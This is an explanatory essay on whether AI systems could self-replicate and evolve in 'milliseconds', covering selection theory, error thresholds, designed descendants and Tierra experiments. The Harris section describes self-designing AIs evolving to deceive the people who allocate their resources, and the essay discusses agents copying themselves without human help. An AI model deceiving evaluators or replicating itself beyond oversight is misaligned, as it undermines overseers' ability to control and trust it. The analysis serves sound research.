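# Self-replicating and evolving AI systems: what evolution in milliseconds would require

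## The claim and the ideas needed to test it

A self-replicating program makes working copies of itself. If the copies differ slightly and some kinds leave more descendants than others, the population changes from generation to generation, much as a population of bacteria does. Biologists call this evolution. Researchers have experimented with such programs since the 1950s. Now that AI systems can write and run software, some writers claim that they will soon reproduce and evolve on their own, far faster than any living thing.

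Most of these AI systems are built on language models. A language model is a program that produces text one piece at a time, based on what it has learned from a very large body of writing about which pieces tend to follow others. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model behaves afterwards. They are stored in files that anyone with access can copy. An agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act, for instance by running commands, reading the results and continuing until a task is finished.

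A model's weights do not change in ordinary use. For now, what an agent learns while working goes into its notes and prompts, and it reaches the weights only if someone trains the model again. This matters for evolution because it limits what a copy can inherit. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) criticises current models for their limited ability to learn autonomously, and proposes a design that would combine learning from observation with learning from action.

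### Evolution in milliseconds

The phrase "mechanical super-organisms" comes from *The Super-Organism Thesis* (2026), a web essay that Johan M. developed in dialogue with the AI system Manus AI. Johan M. divides the history of intelligence into five phases: the capture of energy by the first life, sexual reproduction, human tools and language, the merging of people with their machines, and finally agents that build their own tools. According to the essay, agents in the last phase compete and collaborate, a new super-organism is born, and mechanical intelligence "will iterate in milliseconds", whereas biological evolution needed millions of years. The essay contains no measurements and doesn't explain what one iteration consists of or what would make many agents a single organism.

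The nearest thing to an argument for the number is *The Acceleration of Intelligence*, a timeline on the same website. It gives about 3 billion years for the move from single cells to complex life, 7 million for the emergence of humans, 7,000 for farming and the first civilisations, 140 for industry, 50 for the information age, 14 for the emergence of AI agents and a projected six for super-organisms. "Millisecond Evolution", labelled "speculative", follows after 2030. The early steps are each roughly 50 to 1,000 times shorter than the one before, but from the information age onwards they are only two to four times shorter. Going from six years to between a millisecond and a second would require a step at least nearly 200 million times shorter, and the earlier figures show no trend towards a drop that large.

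A worse problem is that the timeline lists the lengths of eras, while the claim concerns the length of a generation. Short generations don't guarantee fast evolution. Some bacteria divide in under half an hour, yet single-celled life took billions of years to give rise to complex animals.

People on internet forums about AI risk have developed a more careful version of the claim. It concerns "fully autonomous" AI, which would maintain and rebuild its own hardware without human involvement. The forum post *Deconfusing AI and evolution* distinguishes two ways such a system would change. In explicit learning, the system computes new code from its inputs. In implicit learning, code persists because its effects in the world happen to keep it in existence, whether or not anybody designed it to do so.

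Defenders of this version say that code can spread between machines in milliseconds, but that the hardware running it would take weeks to reproduce. They also grant that computers easily correct accidental copying errors, so new variants would have to come mainly from computation, including learning. This claim is better than Johan M.'s because it ties the milliseconds to a specific process, the spread of code between machines. But it still lacks a calculation of how fast a population of such systems would evolve, and a defender who was asked for one left it to others.

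The idea that machines might evolve is much older than computers. Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, set it out in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that The Press of Christchurch printed on 13 June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* appeared. Butler compared the simple lever with the engines of the steamship Great Eastern, found that machines had developed far faster than animals or plants, and concluded that people were creating their own successors. Among machines, he wrote, usefulness to people had played the part that natural selection plays in nature. He also thought machines would depend entirely on people to reproduce, at least until they acquired reproductive organs "in a manner which we are hardly yet able to conceive".

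### What natural selection needs

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ from one another. Different kinds of individuals survive and reproduce at different rates. These differences in survival and reproduction are heritable, so the offspring of parents who leave many descendants tend to leave many too. While all three conditions hold, the population evolves. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most cited summary of the subject, though he also offers his own reformulations. In 1985, Lewontin reworded the heredity condition to say that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals, in a passage Godfrey-Smith quotes in *Evolution and Natural Selection*.

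The conditions don't require genes, or even life. Lewontin pointed out that inheritance through culture would work as well as inheritance through chromosomes. Scarcity isn't necessary either. If one of two bacterial strains in a flask divides faster than the other, they are under natural selection even when they have more food than they can use.

His starkest case, which involves bare molecules, shows that a replicator's fitness depends on its environment and can disappear when the environment changes. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, in a test tube with raw materials and an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying mistakes produced new variants, and some of them took over. One variant resisted a substance that slows the copying. With the substance present, this mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes, compared with 4.1 minutes for the original.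 Over an hour, if the raw materials held out, that difference would multiply the ratio of mutant to original by about forty thousand. Without the substance, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

A very small computer program can meet the same conditions. Programmers use the name "quine", after the logician W. V. O. Quine, for a program that prints its own text; Arbital, an online reference work, gives a two-line example in the programming language Python. The program below is a quine with a defect:

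```
import random
n = 7
t = 'import random\nn = {}\nt = {!r}\nprint(t.format(n + random.choice([-1, 0, 1]), t))'
print(t.format(n + random.choice([-1, 0, 1]), t))
```

When it runs, it prints the same four lines, except that the 7 may have become a 6 or an 8. Suppose a computer starts every printout as a new program and runs each program repeatedly, pausing n seconds between runs (or zero seconds if n is negative). The programs differ in n, and a child's n differs from its parent's by at most one. Programs with a small n print more often and so leave more offspring. All three of Lewontin's conditions therefore hold, and the typical pause will shrink without anyone choosing shorter pauses.

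Then it reaches zero and there is nothing left to improve. The programs keep copying themselves and mutating but never become anything else. Nils Aall Barricelli, who in 1953 became the first person to run evolution experiments on a computer, had met this obstacle earlier, working by hand on graph paper. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history of self-reproducing machines, describes what happened. Barricelli's first rules let whole numbers copy themselves along a strip of squares, with a mutation wherever two copies collided. The population adapted and settled down, and he complained that his numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". He got further only after he changed the rules so that a number needed a helper nearby to copy itself. Cooperating groups of numbers then appeared.

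### A description used twice

The last line of the toy program uses the third line, the text called t, in two ways. It follows t as a pattern to lay out the child's four lines, and it copies t, without interpreting it, between the quotation marks of the child's third line. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (2013), a set of university lecture slides, has a version in plain English, which reads "Print out two copies of the following, the second one in quotes", followed by the same words in quotation marks. Following the instruction reproduces the whole text.

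The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out the general principle by 1948. He wanted machines that could build machines at least as complicated as themselves, but this seemed logically impossible. A machine that builds a copy of itself needs a full description of itself. If the description is part of the machine, it must contain a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann solved this by having the machine use the description twice, once as instructions to follow and once as material to copy without interpreting it.

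His design has three units. Write φ(X) for the description of a machine X.

- The building unit A, given φ(X), constructs X.
- The copying unit B, given φ(X), makes a second φ(X) without interpreting it.
- The control unit C sets B and A to work in turn, attaches the spare description to the new machine, and releases the pair.

So A + B + C, given φ(X), produces X + φ(X). If X is A + B + C itself, the output is (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C), so the machine has reproduced itself along with its description. The description doesn't have to describe itself, because B copies it.

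*Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes, makes clear that using a separate description is not the easiest way to make a copy. But von Neumann wanted machines that could evolve, and the separate description helps with that, as the toy program shows. If we change the last line so that n can jump by 2 instead of 1, but leave t alone, the next child may have a larger n. Its own last line still comes from t and is back to normal, so the change dies out. If we make the same change in t, every descendant inherits it. If we misspell "print" in t, the program still works, but its children crash before they can reproduce. A change in n is heritable and doesn't interfere with copying. Von Neumann allowed for this kind of change too, by letting the machine build an extra device D alongside its copy, so that an alteration in the description of D could be inherited without damaging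 A, B or C.

The alternative is self-inspection, in which a machine examines its own body and copies what it finds. A program does this if it opens its own file and prints the contents. In *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*, Taylor collects arguments that reproduction from a description is better, but concedes that the distinction is less clear in software.

Biologists similarly distinguish the genome, the information passed to offspring, from the organism it helps to build. In the toy program, n and t are the genome, and the running process is what they build. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* traces two names for the organism's role, "vehicle" to Richard Dawkins and "interactor" to David Hull. An interactor interacts with its environment as a cohesive whole and so affects which replicators get copied.

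The obvious candidate for a language model's genome is its weights file. An ordinary copy command duplicates the file without interpreting it, as B would, and the software that loads it plays the part of A. The fit is imperfect because the chips, the electricity and usually the loading software are outside the file. Von Neumann's scheme had the same gap, since he assumed an unlimited supply of parts and set aside energy. His proof therefore shows that self-reproduction is logically possible, but does not explain how a machine would find its materials.

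### Breeding and natural selection

In the toy world, short pauses spread without anyone choosing them. If a person reads the printouts and restarts only the programs with the largest n, the pauses will lengthen instead. Both cases satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but the first is natural selection and the second is breeding. It is still breeding if the person writes another program to do the choosing.

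Writers on machine evolution confused natural selection with breeding almost from the start. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, reproduces a passage from 1860 in which the botanist Asa Gray imagined boats that could have offspring. People would choose the best sorts for each use, and the others would fall out of service. Gray called this natural selection, but it was breeding, because people chose which boats to keep. The economist Alfred Marshall described natural selection correctly in about 1867. He imagined a machine that made others like itself, with small accidental differences. Without anyone choosing among them, the machines best suited to their surroundings would most easily supply themselves with fuel and keep going longest.

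Butler's machines are in the same category as Gray's boats, since watches multiply because people want them. AI models today multiply in much the same way, when developers release them and customers pay for them. An experiment in which a researcher's program scores the variants and keeps the best can show that useful variation exists and that offspring inherit it. It cannot show that the variants would spread without the scoring, and it provides little evidence about which traits would win if they did. A breeder can also choose to reward honesty or thrift, or end the breeding altogether.

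### Six requirements

Lewontin's conditions guarantee that a population will change, but not that it will change quickly, keep improving, or fuse into one larger individual. The claim about millisecond super-organisms depends on all of these. It has six requirements, which can fail separately. For example, a computer worm whose copies are all identical may spread very fast but never adapt.

1. **Copying.** An AI system must carry out every step needed to start a working copy of itself elsewhere, without human help. The toy program does not manage this, because the computer starts its offspring for it. The direct evidence comes from tests of current AI systems and from observation of systems in use.

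2. **Heritable variation.** Copies must differ in ways that their own copies inherit. Perfect file copying gives heredity with no variation, and sloppy copying destroys the genome. Theory sets the limits here, while experiments with self-copying programs and with language models reveal which kinds of change a lineage can survive.

3. **Selection.** Some variants must leave more descendants than others because of what they are like. For the claim as its authors intend it, this has to be natural selection, so breeding experiments count only in part. Which traits would spread is a matter for arguments from biology, and biologists issued a warning on the subject in 2026.

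4. **Adaptation that does not stall.** The population must keep finding new improvements after the easy ones have run out, as Barricelli's plain numbers did not. Long runs of digital evolution bear on this, together with attempts to define and measure what researchers call open-ended evolution.

5. **Short generations.** The time that counts runs from the start of one system to the start of offspring that can themselves reproduce, and copying a file may be only a small part of it. Whether milliseconds are attainable is mostly a question of arithmetic: how much data has to move, how fast, and what the new copy must do before it can copy itself in turn.

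6. **Integration into one individual.** A super-organism is more than a crowd. It has to reproduce as a unit, and selection has to favour or eliminate it as a unit. The evidence is mostly biological. Lewontin describes a mutant of the mould *Aspergillus* in which an abnormal particle in the cell multiplies at the expense of the normal one, although a mould with only the abnormal kind dies. Selection among the particles pulls one way and selection among the moulds pulls the other. Agents that competed for the same processors could face a conflict of that sort, and would have to suppress it before they amounted to a single organism.

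## Theory: what selection needs and how copying errors limit it

Lewontin's three conditions determine whether a population will change, but not by how much. A trait that helps its carriers reproduce can still disappear if they don't reliably pass it on, so calculating the change requires accounting for both selection and faulty inheritance. An equation George Price published in 1970 does this, and it applies to anything that has ancestors and descendants, including programs.

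### The Price equation

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the equation from a few definitions. Each member of a population belongs to one type. Type i makes up a share qᵢ of the population, and each of its members leaves wᵢ offspring and has the value zᵢ for some trait, such as length or speed. Offspring of type i may differ from their parents in this trait, by Δzᵢ on average. The population averages of wᵢ and zᵢ are w̄ and z̄.

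Type i then supplies the share qᵢwᵢ/w̄ of the next generation, and its offspring have the average trait value zᵢ + Δzᵢ. Adding up over all types gives the new average z̄′:

w̄ z̄′ = Σ qᵢwᵢzᵢ + Σ qᵢwᵢΔzᵢ

Now subtract w̄ z̄ from both sides. On the right, the average of w times z minus the product of the two averages is the covariance of w and z, a number that is positive when individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The result is the Price equation:

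w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

In words, mean fitness times the change in the mean trait equals the covariance of fitness and trait, plus the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, weighted by the parent's fitness. The first term is selection, and the second covers everything else, including copying errors.

In an example population of 100 programs, 50 carry some trait (z = 1) and leave two copies each, while the other 50 lack it (z = 0) and leave one each. Mean fitness is 1.5, and the mean trait is the carriers' share, 1/2. The average of w times z is 1, so the covariance is 1 − (1.5 × 1/2) = 1/4. If copying is exact, the second term is zero and the share rises by 1/4 ÷ 1.5 = 1/6, from 1/2 to 2/3. Counting the offspring directly gives the same share, since 100 of the 150 are carriers.

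Suppose instead that carriers pass the trait on only half the time. Their offspring average 1/2 where the parents had 1, so the second term is 1/2 × 2 × (−1/2) = −1/2. The right-hand side becomes 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4, and the trait's share falls by 1/6, to 1/3. This happens even though carriers still have twice as many offspring as non-carriers and the covariance is unchanged. If nothing else changes, the share keeps falling towards zero, to 1/4, then 1/5, and so on. To survive, the trait must reach more than half of the carriers' offspring, so that a carrier leaves more offspring with the trait than a non-carrier leaves in total. If it reaches nine-tenths of them, its share settles at 80 per cent.

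Some biologists regard the equation as empty. Frank quotes a book by Nowak and Highfield that calls it the mathematical equivalent of a tautology, and he points out that he had used the phrase "mathematical tautology" himself, years earlier. He meant that the equation rewrites the total change in another form, which can be worth doing even though it adds no facts. The critics do have a point about prediction. To get from 1/3 to 1/4 in the example, we had to assume that the numbers of offspring and the rate of inheritance would stay the same for another generation, and nothing in the equation guarantees that. It keeps the accounts for one generation at a time. (The types can also be groups of individuals, which matters for the claim about super-organisms.)

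The trait can be fitness itself. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, makes this substitution to obtain a version of a theorem that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1930. If offspring have exactly their parents' fitness, the covariance turns into a variance, and

change in mean fitness = variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness

A variance is never negative, so mean fitness can't fall. In the example the variance is 1/4, and mean fitness rises from 1.5 to about 1.67. As the carriers' share grows from 1/2 to 2/3, 4/5, 8/9 and so on, mean fitness approaches a limit of 2, because selection among exact copies uses up the variation it depends on.

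### How long a genome can be

Unlike the single trait considered so far, a genome consists of many symbols, and one wrong symbol may be enough to spoil it. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a genome can get before copying errors accumulate faster than selection can remove them.

Suppose the genome has L symbols and copying gets each one wrong with probability u, independently of the rest. An offspring is then an exact copy with probability (1 − u)^L, which is the copy fidelity. Suppose also that the original leaves s offspring for every one that a mutant leaves, that all mutants are equally bad, and that no mutant ever turns back into the original. Each original then leaves s(1 − u)^L exact copies for every offspring of a mutant. It can persist only if

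s(1 − u)^L > 1

This is the condition from the carrier example, with s in place of the two copies and (1 − u)^L in place of the rate of inheritance. If we take logarithms and use the fact that ln(1 − u) is close to −u when u is small, the error threshold becomes a limit on length, with L at most about ln(s)/u.

With a tenfold advantage (s = 10) and one error per thousand symbols (u = 0.001), the limit on genome length is about 2,300 symbols. The original's share of the population falls gradually as the genome approaches that length. In this model, the share settles at (s(1 − u)^L − 1)/(s − 1) for a genome of L symbols, which is 56 per cent for 500 symbols, 30 per cent for 1,000 and 4 per cent for 2,000. Beyond 2,300 the original disappears, even though it still reproduces ten times as fast as everything else in the population.

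The limit grows only with the logarithm of the advantage s. Raising s from 10 to 100 doubles the limit to about 4,600 symbols, whereas cutting the error rate to a tenth raises it tenfold. The limit is a problem for early life because a molecule needs a long genome to encode accurate copying machinery, but needs accurate copying to keep a long genome. Programs avoid this problem because the computer they run on provides the accurate copying.

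Eigen's assumption that every mutant is equally bad is pessimistic. If some share of errors does no damage, only the rest count, and the limit rises in proportion. When the damage varies, a less fit lineage can outcompete a fitter one if errors harm it less, which biologists call survival of the flattest. On a landscape where the genome fixes the position and fitness is the height, offspring land at random near their parents. A lineage on a tall, narrow peak loses many offspring down its sides, while one on a low, broad hill keeps most of them.

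Harris gives a formula for the case where both the fitness peak and the scatter of mutations follow bell curves. In ten dimensions, a peak as narrow as the scatter has a long-run growth rate of 0.8 per cent of its height. A peak ten times as wide keeps 61 per cent, so the narrow one would have to be about 75 times as tall to outgrow it. Harris cites experiments on viruses that agree with the basic prediction that genomes on a broader peak can outcompete those on a higher one. When copying errors are frequent, selection may therefore favour genomes that tolerate damage over genomes that perform best.

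### Drift and meltdown

Eigen's calculation assumes a population so large that luck averages out. In a small population, a good program may leave no offspring because its machine crashed, while a mediocre one may leave several. Biologists call such random changes in the shares of variants drift. If ten programs are equally good and the population stays at ten, the descendants of one of them will eventually make up the whole population, and each program has a one in ten chance of being that ancestor.

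Drift limits how small a difference selection can act on. As a rule of thumb, selection reliably removes a harmful variant only when its disadvantage is larger than one divided by the population size. A defect that reduces a program's offspring by 0.1 per cent will spread or vanish mostly by luck in a population of 100 programs, but selection will almost certainly remove it from a population of a million.

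Small populations that reproduce without sex face another danger, called Muller's ratchet, which *The fundamental theorem of natural selection with mutations* traces to a thought experiment by the geneticist Hermann Muller. By chance, the fittest individuals may eventually all fail to leave offspring as fit as themselves. If beneficial mutations and exact reversals are too rare to matter, the population never regains that level of fitness. The second-fittest class is then the fittest, and it can be lost in the same way.

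The risk of losing all the best programs falls steeply as their number grows. Suppose each has a 40 per cent chance of leaving no exact copy. If there are five, the chance that all of them fail is about 1 per cent per generation, and such a loss is more likely than not over a hundred generations. With fifty, the chance per generation is around one in 10²⁰. *Muller's Ratchet and compensatory mutation in Caenorhabditis briggsae mitochondrial genome evolution* lists laboratory experiments in which the ratchet's effects have appeared in viruses, bacteria, yeast and RNA molecules outside any cell.

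Falling fitness can shrink a population, which strengthens drift and makes it easier for harmful mutations to take over, so fitness falls further. When this cycle ends in extinction, it is called mutational meltdown. Doctors might be able to cause it in a virus by giving patients drugs that raise the virus's mutation rate. Lansch‐Justen, Cusseddu and colleagues (2022), in *The extinction time under mutational meltdown driven by high mutation rates*, calculate how long a population under such treatment would last. A shrinking population also produces fewer beneficial mutations, because it has fewer individuals in which they can arise. *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations* calls this mutational drought and finds that it contributes more to extinction than the buildup of harmful mutations does.

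A population of AI agents might well be small by biological standards, because each agent needs expensive hardware. But the ratchet operates only if lost genomes can't be recovered. Unlike with bacteria, anyone who keeps a backup of the best version can restart it.

### Selection for exact copying

This suggests that errors mostly harm the lineage that makes them, so selection should reduce them. In Eigen's formula, a lineage's long-run growth depends on s(1 − u)^L, so of two lineages with the same s and L, the one with the smaller u grows faster. If one lineage spoils a tenth of its offspring and another copies perfectly, the second grows about 38,000-fold relative to the first in a hundred generations, unless the first happens to produce an improvement in the meantime.

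In 1937 the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant asked why organisms still mutate, and found no answer. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* describes three influences on the error rate. Harmful mutations push it down. Beneficial mutations push it up, because a variant that causes more errors can spread along with an improvement it happened to produce. The third influence is the time and energy a cell must spend checking and repairing its DNA to keep errors low.

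Genetic drift limits how low selection can push the error rate, a limit the geneticist Michael Lynch called the drift barrier. Each further reduction in the error rate prevents less harm than the one before, and eventually the benefit becomes too small for selection to act on. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* reports that single-celled species with huge populations have mutation rates 100 to 1,000 times lower than those of vertebrates, as this idea predicts, though whether it explains differences among mammals is less clear.

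Selection against error-prone copying should be stronger in programs than in animals. In a sexual species, the shuffling of chromosomes soon separates a gene that causes errors from the errors it has caused. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* cites an estimate by Lynch that selection therefore acts on only about one generation's worth of the damage such a gene causes. When a program is copied whole, any code that causes errors stays with the errors it has caused. Even without sex, though, mutation rates can evolve in either direction, and *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* describes both increases and decreases in laboratory populations of asexual cells. Some cells that had lost one of their repair systems evolved lower rates by other means.

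Computers remove the obstacles that keep organisms' copying error rates above zero. A copying program can compute a checksum, a short number that depends on the whole file, before and after the transfer and send the file again if the two differ. This takes almost no extra computation. Engineers have already built this accuracy, so it does not have to evolve in small steps that drift could wipe out. The error rate of checked copying is far below the limit at which selection could preserve a file of 10 billion weights at 16 bits each. With a tenfold advantage, that limit is about 1.4 errors per 100 billion bits if every bit matters, which is Eigen's assumption and probably far too strict for a neural network.

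So the error threshold is not a major obstacle to AI systems that copy their own files. The bigger problem is that they may copy too accurately. With perfect copying, selection uses up the existing differences, as in Fisher's theorem, and then evolution stops. If the environment changes, a population of identical copies can't adapt, and its members survive or die together. This state is hard to leave, because a lineage that makes no copying errors can't accidentally produce a descendant that does. Even programs that are able to vary may end up in it, as when lineages in an experiment with language models switched off their own mutation. To keep evolving, such systems need a source of variation other than copying.

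### Random changes to program code

Ordinary software tolerates random change poorly, which limits the obvious remedy of adding errors on purpose. Its parts refer to one another by exact names and positions, so a wrong letter in a name, like the misspelt "print" in the toy program, usually leaves the program referring to something that doesn't exist. Harris counts roughly 7 × 10^2,408,239,965,311 possible programs that fit in a terabyte of memory, and notes that nearly all would crash or loop forever.

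In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) measured how often real programs still pass their tests after random edits. They took 22 programs, with a total of over 150,000 lines of code and 23,151 tests, and randomly deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code. On average, 36.8 per cent of the edited versions still passed all their tests, and the figure was at least 21.2 per cent for every program. Some edits don't affect the result. For example, a common sorting method splits a list and sorts each half, and it can sort either half first.

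Schulte and colleagues present this as surprising robustness, and it is if one expects any change to break a program, but about 63 per cent of the edits still broke something. If successive edits act independently, about one version in 150 survives five of them, and about one in 22,000 survives ten. The edits reused code that already worked elsewhere in the same program, so random changes to single letters would presumably do more damage. However, a program that fails a test might have lost only a minor function and still be able to copy itself.

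Harmless changes can be useful too. Schulte and colleagues planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 variants of each that still passed the remaining tests. For eight of the programs, at least one variant fixed the bug, although nothing had selected for that. So random variation in ordinary code can help, but it is slow and wasteful, and it can only rearrange what is already in the program. The two ways around this are to design a programming language in which programs survive most changes, or to have the parent or some other AI system write the changes deliberately.

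### Designed descendants

Copying errors usually make the transmission term in the Price equation negative, because offspring are on average a little worse than their parents. If parents deliberately improve their offspring, the term becomes positive, and the population can get better even without selection.

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) estimates how much faster this could be. In its model, the environment is randomly in one of two states each generation, and each individual's action is a bet on one of them. Individuals that bet wrong leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members that bet on a state equals that state's probability. The environment then changes permanently, and one state's probability rises from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour, and the rest have the old one.

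Lo and Zhao compare three ways of adapting. Under selection alone, the rare lineage has to outgrow the others. With inherited learning, the other individuals also close 10 per cent of the remaining gap in each generation and pass the improvement on. With self-directed search, these individuals first try a variant that closes a random part of the gap, up to half of it, and then learn as before. Averaged over 200,000 simulated histories, removing 99 per cent of the lost growth took about 145 generations with selection alone, 22 with learning and 6.2 with search. Most of the 145 generations pass before the rare lineage becomes common, which takes about 114 generations according to their formula.

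The model's assumptions partly determine the ranking. Learning and search always move behaviour in the right direction, and the model leaves out mutation, so selection can act only on the lineage present at the start. With these numbers, learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes more than 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation.

Lo and Zhao then drop the assumption about direction. If an evaluator steers the search towards the wrong target, individuals approach it as fast as they would have approached the right one, and trying more variants only gets them there sooner. Selection by real success can still correct the population if some lineage has the right behaviour, but it does so slowly when the error is small. If the evaluator aimed at 0.55 instead of 0.60, the correct lineage's advantage over individuals that had reached 0.55 would be about a sixteenth of its advantage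 over individuals still at 0.40.

### Harris's theory of self-designing AIs

Harris makes no assumption that designed descendants are better than their parents. He arranges all possible programs in an infinite tree, with each program's possible descendants on the branches below it. A program m proposes a descendant n with probability Qₙₘ, and people allocate computing resources to m's descendants in the amount fₘ, which is m's fitness. If yₘ(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, then

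yₙ(t + 1) = Σ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

where the sum runs over all programs m. People control f but not Q, since what a program proposes depends on the program. Because people decide which lines get resources, this is breeding and not natural selection. The tree also has no way back. DNA mutations are small and roughly reversible, but an AI system might design a successor that has little in common with it, and later generations never return to an earlier program.

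Fitness does not have to rise in this model. If each program designs exactly one successor, and each successor is slightly less fit than the last, there is nothing to select between and fitness can fall to zero. Long-run success depends on the fitness of a program's whole line of descent. Harris measures this with the lineage exponent, the line's average growth factor per generation. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 but all its descendants have fitness 2. After ten generations A's line has grown threefold and B's 512-fold, so selecting on first-generation fitness alone would have favored the wrong program.

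Harris then looks for conditions that would make fitness rise. One is that every program has at least some fixed probability η of designing a descendant no less fit than itself. The long-run average is then at least η times the highest fitness the line can reach, but mean fitness can still rise and fall forever. A stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have at least probability η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, mean fitness converges to the highest reachable value and almost all running programs end up with fitness close to it.

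Locked copies work like the backups that stop Muller's ratchet, because the population can't lose what it has already found. But locked programs are also perfect copiers, and Harris proves that under the same conditions they take over the whole population. The population is therefore guaranteed to reach maximum fitness, but nearly all further design ends. If fitness has no upper limit, new designs can keep overtaking the locked ones, but a large share of useless programs may also keep reappearing.

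The result about deception needs more assumptions. Harris assumes that fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving the people who hand out resources. Descendants inherit the two independently, so a deceptive program is neither better nor worse at designing capable successors. With η-locking and an upper limit on fitness, total fitness goes to its maximum. Because the two parts are independent, this requires both to reach their maximum, so the population ends up as capable and as deceptive as possible. This holds however small the reward for deception is, although a smaller reward would presumably take longer to have its effect.

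The conclusion depends heavily on this independence. If deception took effort away from a program's tasks, or if evaluators punished it, the best total might involve little or no deception. Harris suggests allocating resources according to objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. Programs could still find ways to score well without doing what people wanted, but selection would no longer favour deceiving human evaluators in particular.

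Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Programs in it don't communicate or form coalitions, can't combine code from two lineages, and don't change their designs in response to their rivals or to what people do. He doesn't estimate η for any existing system, and Lo and Zhao likewise chose their learning rate for illustration. The proofs establish what follows if programs keep locked copies of themselves, or if deception brings an advantage and has no drawback. Researchers have had to build and run populations of programs to find out how they actually vary and what they pass on.

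## Experiments with programs that copy themselves

In most simulations of evolution, a separate program breeds candidates by storing them as data, scoring them and copying the best. Thomas Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, wanted programs that contained their own copying code, so that nobody would have to score them. Ray (1991) describes Tierra, the simulated computer he built for these programs, in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*.

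### Tierra

Ray chose to simulate a computer partly for safety. Programs that evolved directly on real machines might become viruses that nobody could eradicate, because their code would keep changing. He also thought real machine code was too brittle to evolve much.

Tierra's language has only 32 instructions, each five bits long, and none contains a number. In ordinary machine code, a jump instruction gives the exact address to jump to, so a small shift in the code makes the address wrong. A jump in Tierra is followed by a short pattern of 0s and 1s, and execution moves to the nearest place in memory with the complementary pattern. The target can therefore move without breaking the jump.

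All the programs share a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Each has its own simulated processor, and the system runs the processors in short turns. A program can write only to its own block of memory and a block it reserves for its offspring, but it can read and execute the code of any other program. Once the memory is about 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs. It generally deletes the oldest first, although programs that cause many errors move up the queue. Copying is deliberately unreliable and flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Bits elsewhere in memory occasionally flip too.

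Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, by hand. It is 80 instructions long and only reproduces. It finds the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts their addresses to get its length. It then reserves a block of that size, copies itself into the block one instruction at a time, and releases the copy, which gets its own processor. The program thus reproduces by inspecting itself, without the separate description that von Neumann used. It executes a little over 800 instructions to make each copy. Ray's laptop ran 12 million Tierran instructions an hour, so 375 such programs, enough to fill the memory, would have needed about a minute and a half to reproduce once each.

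Within a few million executed instructions, programs only 45 instructions long appeared. A single flipped bit can produce them. The ancestor marks the start of its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its own end with 1110. If the third digit of the first pattern flips, the two patterns become identical, and the mutant's search for its own end stops at the start of the copying routine. It copies only the 45 instructions up to that point, so its offspring have no copying routine. When one of them calls the routine, the search for the pattern continues into neighbouring memory. If an ancestor is close enough, the short program's processor executes the ancestor's routine and makes a copy of the short program.

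These programs were parasites that couldn't reproduce alone, but they were quicker to copy than their hosts and competed with them for space. When parasites became too common, hosts were scarce and many parasites found no copying routine within reach. Their failed calls counted as errors, so the reaper deleted these parasites and the hosts recovered.

Some 79-instruction programs then became resistant to the parasites, but a 51-instruction parasite appeared that could live on them. Ray also found what he called hyper-parasites. When a parasite's processor enters a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine keeps control and loads the processor with the hyper-parasite's address and length. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct. The surviving programs were close relatives, and among them a shorter kind spread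 that could reproduce only next to others like itself. Cheaters of 27 instructions then invaded by sitting between two such neighbours and capturing the processor as it passed from one to the other.

Nobody had designed any of this, and Ray had allowed it only by leaving memory readable. The parasites are the clearest evidence that natural selection works in software, because no scoring rule could have specified them. They also helped more sizes of program survive. In a test without mutation, Ray started with 20 sizes of host, and only the eight smallest remained after 30 million instructions. With a parasite added, 16 sizes, including the parasite, remained after 35 million.

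Still, Ray's settings influenced what evolved. He studied these relationships in detail only in runs that favoured short programs. His longest runs, which lasted up to 2.86 billion executed instructions, favoured neither short nor long programs. Programs around 80 instructions long dominated these runs for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Within another one or two million, programs 400 to 800 instructions long replaced them, and the range of sizes never changed substantially after that. One run that favoured large programs produced some longer than 23,000 instructions, though longer programs aren't necessarily more capable.

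Two of the long-running communities died out shortly after their dominant programs had grown from around 400 instructions to between 700 and 1,400. Ray had left the mutation rate unchanged as the genomes grew. At his rates, copying errors alone would spoil between a third and two-thirds of the copies of a 1,000-instruction program. He suggested that the genomes may have "melted", as we would expect from Eigen's error threshold.

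*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) calls Tierra's dynamics "limited but interesting", which fits the long runs better than Ray's description of its evolution as open-ended. A likely reason for the limits is that Tierra's programs have so little to adapt to. They can become quicker to copy, and they can exploit or resist one another, but no other ability brings them more memory or processor time.

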